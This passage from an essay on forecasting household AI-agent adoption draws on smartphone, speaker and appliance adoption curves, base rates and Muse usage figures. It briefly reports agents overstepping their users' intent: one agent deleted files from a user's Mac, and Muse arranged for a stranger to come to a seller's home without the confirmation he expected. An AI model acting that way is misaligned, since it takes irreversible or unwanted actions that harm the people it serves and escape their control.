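# Consumer technology adoption curves as base rates for forecasting AI agents in the home

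## Household AI agents, adoption curves and base rates

A household AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for members of a home, such as buying, booking or sending messages, without anyone directing each step. Meta and OpenAI both launched consumer agents of this kind, Muse and Dots, in the second half of 2026, and Amazon has built similar abilities into its voice assistant, Alexa. A few months of data on Muse and Dots is too little to forecast how quickly such agents will spread, so forecasters have to use the longer records of other products, such as smartphones, smart speakers and robot vacuum cleaners. This approach is part of the study of diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population over time, and it relies on adoption curves and base rates.

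### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

In Tacoma, Washington, parents who want a place in a public children's swimming class can register with Parks Tacoma from 9 am on the first day of each registration period. They are supposed to pick a class that suits the child's age, and a guide helps them find the right level based on the child's skills, confidence and experience in the water.

A chatbot can explain the levels, suggest one for a nervous six-year-old and say when registration opens, but the parent does everything else. Some chatbots can do a little more. AI-Empowered Mom, a newsletter for parents, offers a ready-made prompt that has an assistant look up the opening dates for summer camps and put reminders in the family's calendar. The parent still has to sign the child up on the morning registration opens.

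With an agent, the parent states the goal (a beginners' class, a weekday afternoon, below a certain price) and leaves. The software reads the guide, compares class times with the family calendar and waits until nine o'clock. It then opens the registration page, logs in with the parent's account and fills in the form. It may stop for approval before it pays, and afterwards it adds the lessons to the calendar. Hardly any of this takes more knowledge than a chatbot has, but the agent also has access to accounts and delegated authority, meaning permission to do certain things without asking. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after its user closes the app and checks back before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Users decide whether it can only read their mail or also send messages.

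In practice, long tasks often go wrong. In *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, Wright (2026) had the agent reserve a restaurant table and add it to a calendar. It did so promptly, but chose a restaurant well above the price range Wright had set. Children's paperwork went worse in a trial described in The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026), where a Google login blocked a school sign-up form and a Girl Scouts renewal failed when the payment page timed out. Two reviewers' errands can't show how often agents fail, but they suggest that long tasks are fragile mostly where the agent has to get through someone else's website. Some companies also restrict agents. United Airlines prohibits bots, as Wright discovered, and the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents,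 according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

A household AI agent usually has one account holder, though several people usually live in the home. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios, for *AI moves into family life*, that one person's use of AI at home affects everyone who lives there. The same article mentions Jesse Genet, a mother in a family with seven children, whose agents shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork, although most of the people whose lives they arrange did not sign up for them.

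### Three forms of agent

Software agents such as Muse and Dots run on a phone or computer, or on a remote machine that the user reaches through one. The household buys no new equipment, and a person can start using such an agent in an evening and abandon it just as fast. But such agents need access to other apps. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart home apps among the things Muse needs to connect to.

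Other agents arrive in devices that households already own. Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's assistant, is the clearest case. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reported in July that Amazon was adding deeper control of smart home products and a voice checkout for bookings. By October, Amazon's Echo smart speaker could book a holiday, as Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, reports that the upgrade is free to all members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme. A seller can reach many homes at once this way because it only has to update the software on existing speakers, but that does not mean households will use the agent to book anything.

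Most robots now in homes do a single physical job, such as vacuuming or mowing. They are of interest mainly as forerunners of machines that might tidy a room or load a dishwasher. A factory has to build each robot, and a household has to buy it, find floor space for it and get it repaired.

These categories overlap (Alexa+ also works through an app and on the web), but a forecaster who ignores them will make errors. An app, a free upgrade and an expensive machine face different obstacles, and there is no reason to expect all three to spread at the same rate.

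### The adoption curve

An adoption curve is the share of people or households that have a technology, plotted against time. For technologies that succeed, it tends to look like a stretched S.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 homes, a new appliance goes on sale. After three years only 50 homes have one, because it is expensive, the first version is awkward, and most people have never seen it work. Then sales pick up, and the appliance is in 130 homes after four years, 300 after five and 520 after six. The point at which slow early sales turn into rapid growth is called the takeoff. After eight years 750 homes have the appliance, and the number then rises slowly to about 800 and stays there. That level, 80 percent of the town, is the ceiling. The remaining homes cannot afford the appliance, have no use for it or object to it.

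Imitation is the usual explanation for the S-shaped adoption curve. A few people buy a new product on their own judgement, and others buy it because they have seen it at a friend's house or heard it praised. Each new owner gives other people more chances to see it, so adoption speeds up, then slows as fewer homes are left without the product. Two standard formulas, the logistic curve and the Bass model, describe this process mathematically.

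Forecasting is hard because the early part of the curve gives very little information about the later part. Fifty homes after three years is normal for a product that eventually reaches 800 homes, but also for one that stops at 60, and many products do stop. Sales figures from the first three years can't distinguish the two, so a forecaster needs another source of information. The most obvious one is what happened to similar products after their third year.

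### Forecasting from comparable cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to tell a story about a failure of his own that illustrates both terms.

In the 1970s Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team had been meeting for about a year when he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated the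 present team slightly below average, though his own estimate minutes earlier had been in line with everybody else's. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished the inside view from the outside view. The inside view bases an estimate on details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far. The outside view sets those details aside and uses the outcomes of similar cases instead. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers are strongly inclined to treat each problem as unique, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they anchor them on plans and scenarios. "Outside view" has since picked up looser meanings, as noted on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with forecasters. The narrow meaning, an estimate from a class of similar past cases, is the useful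 one for adoption curves.

One anecdote proves little, and Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's figure was surely a fluke. Public works offer better evidence because planners have left hundreds of written forecasts to check. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that new rail lines drew on average 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast, and that the forecasts had not improved in thirty years. If poor data were to blame, the errors should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve, but they did neither. Flyvbjerg instead blames honest optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, where promoters inflate the benefits to get a project approved. None of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues reviewed had used a reference class.

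Both causes are easy to imagine in the market for household agents. In *The $330 billion opportunity in household AI* (2026), a study sponsored by Meta, the consulting firm PwC estimates that AI support could cut the time US households spend on the chores and care it covers by 18 to 42 percent. This estimate is an inside view, built up from tasks and capabilities. It may well be right about what the technology could do, but households can take years to adopt a useful product.

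Flyvbjerg's procedure has three steps. The forecaster first picks a reference class that is broad enough for statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for its members to be comparable. The forecaster then establishes the spread of outcomes within that class, including failures, and finally decides where in that spread the new case belongs. Kahneman describes the final step as using the details of the case to adjust a baseline prediction. For example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess that her height is the average for women in the city. If they then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, they should guess higher.

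Base rates seem to be a sensible starting point for forecasting AI agents, as for anything else, but with a wider margin of error than for a new version of a familiar product. The serious objection to using them is that nothing like these agents has existed before. Flyvbjerg accepts much of this objection. He writes that the outside view can miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent, and that a reference class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies". His railways were new to the cities that built them, but many railways already existed elsewhere. No earlier consumer product could read a family's mail and spend its money on a loosely worded request. Still, much of what slows a product's adoption in the home has little to do with how clever it is. People have to hear of it, pay for it, trust it, learn it and keep using it after the novelty has gone, as they did with the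 smart speaker.

### Why the speed of adoption matters for safety

A fault in an agent differs from a fault in a chatbot because the agent may have acted before anyone notices. In an example from Axios, an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she had given it access to her email. The agent's maker can repair the software remotely, but the repair does not restore a deleted file or unsend a message. Such faults also affect more than one home, because every household that uses the same agent runs much the same software. A trick that makes the agent misbehave in one home will probably work in others.

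The number of homes exposed to a fault therefore depends on how far the product has spread by the time somebody fixes it. Suppose the appliance in the invented town has had a hidden defect since its launch, which takes three years to find and fix. By then, 50 homes have the appliance. If adoption were twice as fast and nothing else changed, the town would reach in three years the point it would otherwise reach in six, and the defect would be in 520 homes. Doubling the speed multiplies the exposure by about ten because the three years now include the steep part of the curve.

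The comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, since a product in more homes also has more people to find its faults. A defect that goes unnoticed for three years among 50 owners might go unnoticed for only one among several hundred. But this helps mainly with faults that users can see. A family will notice a double booking but may never notice that an agent has passed its address to a stranger. Testing for faults of that sort has to happen before adoption takes off, and developers and regulators can arrange that only if they have some idea of when the takeoff will be.

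To forecast how quickly households will adopt AI agents, a forecaster first decides what counts as adoption, then chooses technologies to compare agents with and reads their adoption records. The forecaster fits a curve to those records and adjusts it for how agents differ, chiefly in their price and the trust they require. The forecaster then states a forecast with its margin of error and uses it to work out when the safety work must be done.

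## Deciding what counts as adoption, and where agents stand now

By mid-October 2026, about 10 million people had downloaded the Muse app, and about 2.5 million used it on a single day. Both are reasonable estimates of how many users Muse had, but a forecast that agents will reach a tenth of homes could come true years earlier if it counts downloads than if it counts daily users. Forecasters therefore have to pick a measure before looking at any adoption curve.

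### A ladder of measures

Measures of adoption can be ordered from loosest to strictest, usually with fewer people meeting each one than the one before. The loosest is downloads, which include a parent who saw an advertisement, installed an agent and never opened it. The next is setting up the agent, which takes slightly more effort. Axios reports that Muse users can name their agent, create an avatar and choose how it communicates. Weekly use comes next, then daily use. A stricter measure counts people who have given the agent access to accounts or a means of payment, so that it can log in to the swimming pool's website and pay for a class. The strictest counts people who let the agent act unattended, perhaps by telling it to book any beginners' class that becomes available without checking with them.

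The order is not strict, because the lower rungs measure how much people use an agent and the upper ones measure what they let it do. Someone may ask an agent questions every day without ever connecting a bank card, while another person lets it reorder cat food once a month and uses it for nothing else.

Permission also has several dimensions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), an online survey of 289 people in the US, found that respondents distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out, how closely they wanted to work with it, how far it should lead, and where a human should keep authority. In their written answers, they tended to favour letting the AI do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final decision. The survey was small, and what people say they want may differ from what they do once an agent is on their phone. Still, the findings are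 a reason not to treat "gave the agent access" as one uniform step.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies the auto-purchase line, the point at which a shopping agent should stop and ask its user before buying. A model trained on a few dozen of one person's judgements predicted that person's line better than any of the general policies tested. Two people who have both connected a payment card may therefore have given their agents quite different permissions.

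### Naming a measure, a population and a date

"Agents will be common in homes by 2030" is a forecast that can hardly fail. "At the end of 2030, somebody in 30 percent of US households will be using an AI agent at least once a week" can fail, because it names a rung of the ladder, a population and a date. (The 30 percent is only an illustration.)

The easiest mistake in defining adoption is to leave out how much the AI must do on its own. In its study of household AI, PwC assumes that adoption among US households will rise from 11 percent in 2026 to 40 percent in 2031, or about 30 percent growth a year. PwC specifies the population and the date, but it defines AI broadly enough to include a system that drafts a checklist or summarises a document on request, and it favours tools that leave decisions with the caregiver. A parent who asks a chatbot for a meal plan would apparently count. The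 40 percent may be a sensible assumption about AI help in general, but using it as a forecast for agents would give a starting figure that is much too high.

The choice of population matters because app usage figures count people, while the question here is about homes. The US has a little over 130 million households, with an average of about two adults each. Suppose every home has exactly two adults and 10 percent of adults use an agent. If users always live with other users, 10 percent of homes have an agent. If no two users share a home, 20 percent do. If people adopt independently of whoever they live with, the share is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

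When a share *p* of adults uses an agent, the share of two-adult homes with at least one user is between *p* and 2*p*, capped at 100 percent. If the two adults adopt independently, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)². The real share is probably between that figure and *p*, since couples share an income and copy each other's habits. When half of all adults use agents, anywhere from half of homes to all of them could have a user, so a forecaster who switches between counting adults and counting homes can make adoption appear to rise or fall sharply when it hasn't changed. Counting accounts can instead understate the number of users, because a single account on a kitchen speaker may serve five people.

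A download count taken during a launch needs an exact date. Muse's downloads roughly doubled in the first three weeks of October, so "5 million downloads in October" and "10 million downloads in October" are both true.

### Where Muse stands

Meta launched Muse in the US and Canada on September 8, 2026. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, according to Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. A slightly later estimate was 10.2 million. Sensor Tower put daily users at 2.5 million on October 16. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up an agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

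The weekly figure is older, from around October 1. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* draws on Meta's internal data, which showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way. Hutchinson (2026) reports about 5 million downloads at that time in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*.

| Measure | Latest figure for Muse | Share of US households, if every user lived in a different one |
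|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 10.2 million (US, about October 20) | 8% |
| Set up | More than 10 million (US and Canada, October 21) | 8% |
| Used weekly | More than 4 million (about October 1) | 3% |
| Prompted weekly | More than 3 million (about October 1) | 2% |
| Used daily | 2.5 million (October 16) | 2% |
| Given access to accounts or payment | No public count | Unknown |
| Left to act unattended | No public count | Unknown |

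The percentages are close to upper limits because some users live together, some users in the lower rows are Canadian, and some people who downloaded the app never opened it. So at most about 8 percent of US households had downloaded Muse by late October, and at most about 2 percent had someone using it on a typical day.

Zuckerberg said that a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily. A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million, which matches Sensor Tower's outside estimate. The setup figure adds little to the download figure. Sensor Tower counted 10.9 million downloads worldwide, so either nearly everyone who installed the app set up an agent, in which case setup is a weak test of adoption, or the two counts differ in some way that makes them hard to compare.

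The million or so people who used Muse in a given week without prompting it are harder to interpret. Some may have only opened a notification. Others may have given a standing instruction earlier that the agent was still carrying out, which would make them some of its most committed users. More frequent use of a social media app generally means more attachment, but a good agent may need less attention as its user comes to trust it.

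The evidence about the upper rungs is only indirect. Osmonbekov reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse, that the average purchase is over $200, and that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. Some people are clearly letting Muse spend real money. But the average purchase doesn't show how many people are buying, and a few plane tickets can raise it a lot. *Preference Is Not Permission* reports that shoppers across the industry have so far made limited use of checkout by agents.

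People may also reach the top rung without realising it. EconoTimes reports that Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had allowed Muse to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without a fresh prompt each time. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard, but Robb had expected to confirm once more before anybody came to his building. A Meta executive said the company's review found no breach of privacy controls, which may well be right, since Robb had given the permission. But if he had been asked in a survey the day before whether his agent could invite strangers to his home, he would presumably have said no. A survey of users and a count of permission settings could therefore give very different totals for unattended use.

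The newest public figures for Muse date from October. Meta has since launched it in Japan, on October 23 (AiSeek, *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan*, 2026), and in the UK, in late November (Clifton, *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, 2026). If Meta's next count is global, a forecaster will have to exclude the new countries before comparing it with the October figures, or the launches abroad will look like faster adoption in American homes.

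### How launch figures mislead

Only 11 apps besides Muse have reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days, and all of them were games such as Fortnite and Pokémon GO except Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, and the streaming service Disney+, according to Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). But Meta can promote a new app inside Facebook and Instagram, and its apps have 3.6 billion daily users. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse also accounted for 23 percent of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39 percent in the first weeks of October.

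The downloads are real, but advertising can bring in people who would otherwise have come a year later, or who would never have come and will not stay. Either way, the adoption curve starts more steeply, even if its ceiling is no higher. A forecast that extends that early slope therefore depends partly on Meta's advertising budget.

Download totals can also include people who wanted something else. In 2025 Meta turned Meta View, the app for setting up its Ray-Ban glasses, into the Meta AI app. Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* (2025) estimates that the old app already had 2.5 million downloads and that the renamed one added 788,000 in its first five days. By that estimate, most of the total at that point came from people who had installed software for their glasses, so it would have overstated interest in the chatbot.

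One-time trials are probably the largest source of error. The usual check for them is retention, the share of new users still using a product after a given number of days. Sensor Tower estimates that 30 percent of Muse's US users returned seven days after installing it and 23 percent after fourteen days. The averages for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were 19 and 16 percent. That is a good result for Muse, though an agent that reports back on its errands gives people more reasons to open the app than a chatbot does. Muse's lead also narrowed in the second week, when it lost nearly a quarter of its remaining users and the chatbots lost about a sixth of theirs. Two measurements are too few to show where retention will level off, and a forecast several years ahead depends far more on that level than on retention in the first two weeks.

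Fast-rising downloads can hide these losses. Muse's daily users grew by 15 percent, or about 330,000 people, in the week to October 16, while the app was gaining roughly 2 million downloads a week. If 30 percent of one week's new users were still active a week later, they alone would supply about 600,000 daily users. This rough calculation suggests that many earlier users were leaving, though new users more than replaced them. Once downloads slow, daily use could fall even if people like the product as much as before.

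Companies also choose which measures to publish. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse's start was "more than twice the level that Threads started at". But Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he had claimed over 100 million users for Threads five days after its release, and Muse needed six weeks to reach about a tenth of that number. The comparison must therefore rest on something other than total users, possibly the share who come back daily. Engagement with Threads was already falling about two weeks after launch, but it later recovered and grew, so neither a record launch nor an early drop proves whether a product will last.

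### Dots, Grok Bot and Alexa+

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29 for its Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) describes this as a strategy of starting with power users. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and to users in Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not give a user count in either announcement.

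Dots will be hard to place on the ladder even when a count appears. It is a feature of ChatGPT with no separate download, so a count of subscribers who can use it would show only how many people OpenAI has offered it to. Alexa+ has the same problem, because a Prime member who only asks it for the weather has the upgrade but has not yet used it as an agent. Each Dots user started with one dot, but OpenAI plans to let several work together, so there may eventually be more agents than people using them.

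*Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceX, came out in August and had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September. This is a stricter measure than any Meta has published, because people who pay and come back every week are unlikely to be trying the product once out of curiosity. But it is a poor guide to home use, because SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, called businesses the fastest-growing category of customer and listed IT, sales, marketing and engineering among the uses. Even if all 800,000 users lived in separate American homes, those homes would be only 0.6 percent of US households.

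### Evidence from earlier agents

Before Muse and Dots, most consumer agents worked through a web browser. *FP-Agent* (2026) names Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome among the most prominent. Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant that can click through websites for its user. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) summarises a study of Comet's usage, which suggests that the first people to take up agents were mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude also rises with a country's income per person.

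It would be a mistake to assume that other households will follow at the same pace. The people who took up Comet early tend to have jobs that involve a browser all day, and they can learn at work what an agent is good for. Much other early evidence is about work as well. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many different models, programming accounted for 58 percent of the text that models processed, according to a study cited in *How are AI agents used?*

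Usage also varies with the setting. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines data on how individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. The staff can use it without limit and share a good deal of knowledge about what works. The paper treats their behaviour as a possible picture of future use, when there are few barriers to adoption. Individual users, the closest match to families, vary widely, and many have barely fitted Codex into their routines. A total of weekly users hides most of this difference, because it counts an engineer at OpenAI and a parent experimenting on a Sunday in the same way.

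A user's rung also depends on the product's design. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features of agents on the market, reports that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet carries on by itself once a user has started it. Two people who each use an agent once a week may therefore be on different rungs only because they chose different products. A company could also move all its users closer to unattended use by changing a default setting, without any household deciding to trust its agent more.

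### A working definition

For a forecast about homes, it is most practical to count a household as having adopted an AI agent when at least one member uses one at least once a week. This excludes most people who tried an agent once, and it suits chores such as food shopping and school paperwork, which seldom need attention every day. Surveys can measure weekly use, and companies sometimes publish it. But the definition misses a family whose agent renews a prescription on its own once a month, and it includes people who only ask their agent questions. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of how many households give an agent access to their accounts and how many let it act unattended, especially if the purpose is to judge how much harm a fault could do.

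On this definition, the starting point can only be a range. Muse had at least 2.5 million weekly users in mid-October, because it had that many daily users. At the start of the month, weekly users equalled about 80 percent of downloads. At that ratio, Muse would have had about 8 million weekly users by October 20, but the ratio almost certainly fell as more people had time to lose interest. Muse alone had therefore probably reached 2 to 6 percent of US households, more likely in the lower half of that range. In the invented town of 1,000 homes, that would be 20 to 60 homes, about as many as had the appliance before anyone could tell whether it would take off.

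## Choosing the technologies to compare with

Green and Armstrong (2004) suspect that people look for a comparison that supports the forecast they already have in mind, and stop when they find one. Their example in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which US Environmental Protection Agency officials approved after comparing it with only one other site, Milford Haven in Wales. The officials considered Milford Haven the most similar case, although it had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

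Forecasters of household AI agents could easily do the same. An enthusiast will compare them to the smartphone, and a sceptic to 3D television. As long as Muse is in only a few percent of homes, both comparisons fit the facts, so the forecast depends heavily on which products go into the reference class.

### Features that should match

Six features are worth checking because each affects how fast or how far a product can spread. The most obvious is price, since people try a free product out of curiosity and drop it without regret, but hesitate before buying one. Needing new hardware slows adoption further, because many households wait until the old machine breaks. Price and hardware both favour software agents and Alexa+ over robots.

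It also matters whether a product serves one person or the whole home. Anyone can start using a phone app without asking the family, but everyone who lives in the home has to at least tolerate a microphone in the kitchen or a robot that moves around the house.

Some products are less useful when few people have them, and some need new infrastructure. The telephone had both problems. Bell patented it in 1876, but landlines took about a century to reach saturation in US homes. The World Economic Forum (2018) attributes the delay to the network that companies had to build and to the small value of a telephone when few others have one. Agents have less of either problem, because they use internet connections that homes already have, and one family's agent works even if no neighbour has one. More users would still help a little, because websites that now block agents would lose more customers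 by doing so.

The sixth feature is the harm a product can do when it fails. A microwave oven usually ruins a meal at worst, while an agent can spend money or send a private message to the wrong person. Cautious people have good reason to let others try an agent first.

| Technology | Free to start | Runs on equipment the home already has | Users | More useful as others join | Needs new infrastructure | Harm when it fails | Closest form of agent |
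|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | No | No | One person | Yes | Partly | High | Software agent |
| Chatbots | Yes | Yes | One person | Slightly | No | Medium | Software agent |
| Home internet | No | Partly | Whole home | Yes | Yes | Medium | Software agent |
| Smart speakers | No | No | Whole home | Slightly | No | Low | Agent in a speaker |
| Robot vacuums | No | No | Whole home | No | No | Low | Home robot |
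| Microwave ovens | No | No | Whole home | No | No | Low | Home robot |

These entries are judgements, and some are debatable. Chatbots match software agents on everything except harm, but their record is only a few years long. Smartphones and home internet match on fewer points, but they are worth including because people came to trust both with their bank details.

Counting shared features would group smart speakers with household robots, since households have to buy both kinds of device. For Alexa+, past smart speaker adoption is useful mainly for estimating how many homes an update can reach, not how quickly those homes will start using it. Microwave ovens resemble a future household robot less than robot vacuums do, but their adoption curve is complete because nearly every American home now has a microwave.

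Most long adoption records are for equipment that people had to buy. Software agents can spread soonest, but they have the fewest close comparisons.

The table also leaves out whether a product entertains people or saves them work. Radios and televisions spread faster than washing machines and vacuum cleaners, probably because the whole family enjoyed a television, while a washing machine mostly helped whoever did the laundry. Agents mainly do chores, which is a reason to expect them to spread more slowly than smartphones did.

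### How long earlier products took

The usual source for long adoption curves is Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies*, which covers 1860 to 2019. It combines a dataset by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn with more than a dozen other sources. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) gives the time each product needed to go from about 10 to 90 percent of US households. The car took 74 years, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and colour television 19.

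If household agents reached 10 percent of homes in 2028, they would reach 90 percent in 2047 at the colour television's pace and in 2102 at the car's. A range this wide is of little use until the forecaster has a reason to prefer one end.

The curves also measure different things. According to the notes to *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)*, the car series counts households, the smartphone series counts adults, and the podcast series counts everyone aged 12 or over who has ever listened to one. The podcast series is therefore closer to a count of downloads than of regular users. The smartphone curve would be higher if it counted households, as the car curve does.

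### Is adoption getting faster?

The four times from the car to colour television suggest that adoption keeps speeding up, as Tech Brew concludes, but the size of the speed-up depends on the starting point. The telephone took about 100 years to go from invention to saturation, but 66 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States*, which repackages the Our World in Data series, gives about 80 years for the telephone to go from early adoption to near-saturation, and about a decade for smartphones to reach a majority. Timing the telephone from its invention in 1876 and the smartphone from the first iPhone in 2007 exaggerates the acceleration, because other smartphones had been on sale for years by then.

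The trend also depends on which product comes first. Adoption speeds up sharply in a list that runs from the car to colour television, but slows down if the list starts with black-and-white television instead. Black-and-white television went from about 9 percent of US households in 1950 to 87 percent in 1960, faster than colour television later spread.

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, avoided some of these problems by applying one measure to 31 electrical household products sold in the US between 1923 and 1996. He estimated how long each took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its own ceiling. For a product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946, the answer was 13.8 years. For one that reached 5 percent in 1980, it was 6.9 years, which means that speed had grown by about 2 percent a year. (A product with a low ceiling can score well on this measure. If it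 levels off at 30 percent of homes, it only has to go from 3 to 27 percent.)

Van den Bulte then traced almost all the differences in speed to rising purchasing power, swings in unemployment, demographic change and the changing mix of products. No trend remained after he controlled for these factors.

The forecast depends heavily on why adoption has sped up. If adoption speed rose by 2 percent a year just with the passage of time, a product reaching 5 percent of homes in 2026 would need less than three years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. If higher incomes and different products caused the acceleration, a forecaster should compare incomes and products directly. A forecaster who speeds up the curve once for the later date, and again because agents are cheap relative to incomes, may be counting the same cause twice.

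His results also complicate the example of the telephone. Radio, television and mobile phones needed large infrastructure investments, yet they spread faster than other products once they reached 5 percent of households. Missing infrastructure seems to delay the start of adoption more than it slows later growth.

Researchers still dispute whether any acceleration remains to be explained. For home appliances alone, the year of introduction has shown no statistical relationship with speed of adoption. For consumer electronics, however, *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) found that imitation, one of the two forces in the Bass model, was stronger for products launched after 1995 than for earlier ones. Newer products have shorter sales histories, which tend to inflate estimates of imitation, but the increase remained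 after the analysis allowed for this. The paper suggests online word of mouth and rapidly falling prices as possible causes. Some acceleration is probably real for electronics, but that does not justify automatically extending the trend to agents.

### The wait before takeoff

Measuring from 10 percent leaves out the slow years at the start. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) studied those years for new kinds of household product. Sales of successful products typically stayed low and then jumped, on average by more than 400 percent. For 16 categories introduced after the Second World War, this takeoff came six years after launch on average, when 1.7 percent of households had the product and the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level. Categories introduced before the war took 18 years.

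The 1.7 percent is a better guide for home robots than for Muse, because the households in Golder and Tellis's data had bought a machine, often for hundreds of dollars, which shows more commitment than installing an app. So household agents may not have taken off yet, even though Muse alone was probably in 2 to 6 percent of US households in October.

The takeoff date predicted by the six-year average also depends on when agents began. It is 2031 if we count from the browser agents of 2025, 2032 if we count from Muse's launch, and 2020 if we count from Amazon's first Echo speaker in 2014. Six years is not a settled figure either. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), a review of the research, gives an average of ten years for "really new" consumer durables.

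A forecaster can instead look for the conditions that cause a takeoff. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) argues that sales start low because the first versions of a product are primitive, and take off after new firms enter the market and quality improves. It argues against treating price cuts as the main driver. Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX all offer software agents now, so new firms have entered that market. Quality is harder to judge because agents still get stuck on school sign-up forms.

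### Products that failed

All these averages leave out products that never took off, because those products have no takeoff date. 3D television is one example. *Avatar* filled cinemas in the winter of 2009, manufacturers brought 3D sets to American shops in 2010, and the sports broadcaster ESPN launched a 3D channel that June. A forecaster at the time would naturally have compared 3D with colour television, since both improved the picture on a device that nearly every home already had, and both needed broadcasters to make new programmes.

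But viewers had to wear special glasses, everyone on the sofa needed a pair, and there was little to watch. ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013. Samsung dropped 3D from its new televisions in 2016, and LG and Sony followed in 2017. The six features in the table would not have helped much to predict this failure, because colour and 3D television would have nearly identical rows. Ownership figures could also mislead, because manufacturers built 3D into many of their better sets, so some households acquired it without wanting it, much as Prime members now receive Alexa+.

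WebTV, a box that connected a television to the internet, went on sale in 1996 for people who had no computer. Microsoft bought the company the next year and closed the service in 2013. At its height it had about a million subscribers, or roughly 1 percent of US households, while most American homes got the internet through computers and later phones. Someone who correctly forecast that families would go online could still have been wrong to expect them to do it through a box on the television. A device built for AI agents could likewise fail even if agents became common.

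Neither product appears in the Our World in Data set, whose more than 40 series mostly cover technologies that lasted. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted is called survivorship bias. Forecasters can introduce it unintentionally because, as Goodwin and colleagues point out in their review, only successful products have sales histories long enough for a reliable curve.

Suppose that in the invented town, ten appliances have each reached 50 homes after three years. Four go on to reach 800 homes, and six stop at 60. A forecaster who has records of only the four successes will predict 800 homes for the next appliance. Including the failures lowers the average to 356, but none of the ten ended near that number. A more informative forecast gives a 40 percent chance of about 800 homes and a 60 percent chance of about 60.

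The proportion of failures is much harder to find for real products. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes on this research, lists failed products among the subjects that future studies should include. The published curves do not give the chance of failure, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately and should say so.

### Testing forecasts by analogy

Goodwin and colleagues tested forecasts based on comparable products, using US sales records for consumer electronics. They fitted Bass curves to 23 products launched before 1995, such as video recorders and cordless telephones. They then used those curves to forecast the yearly sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They measured the average absolute gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of each product's average yearly sales.

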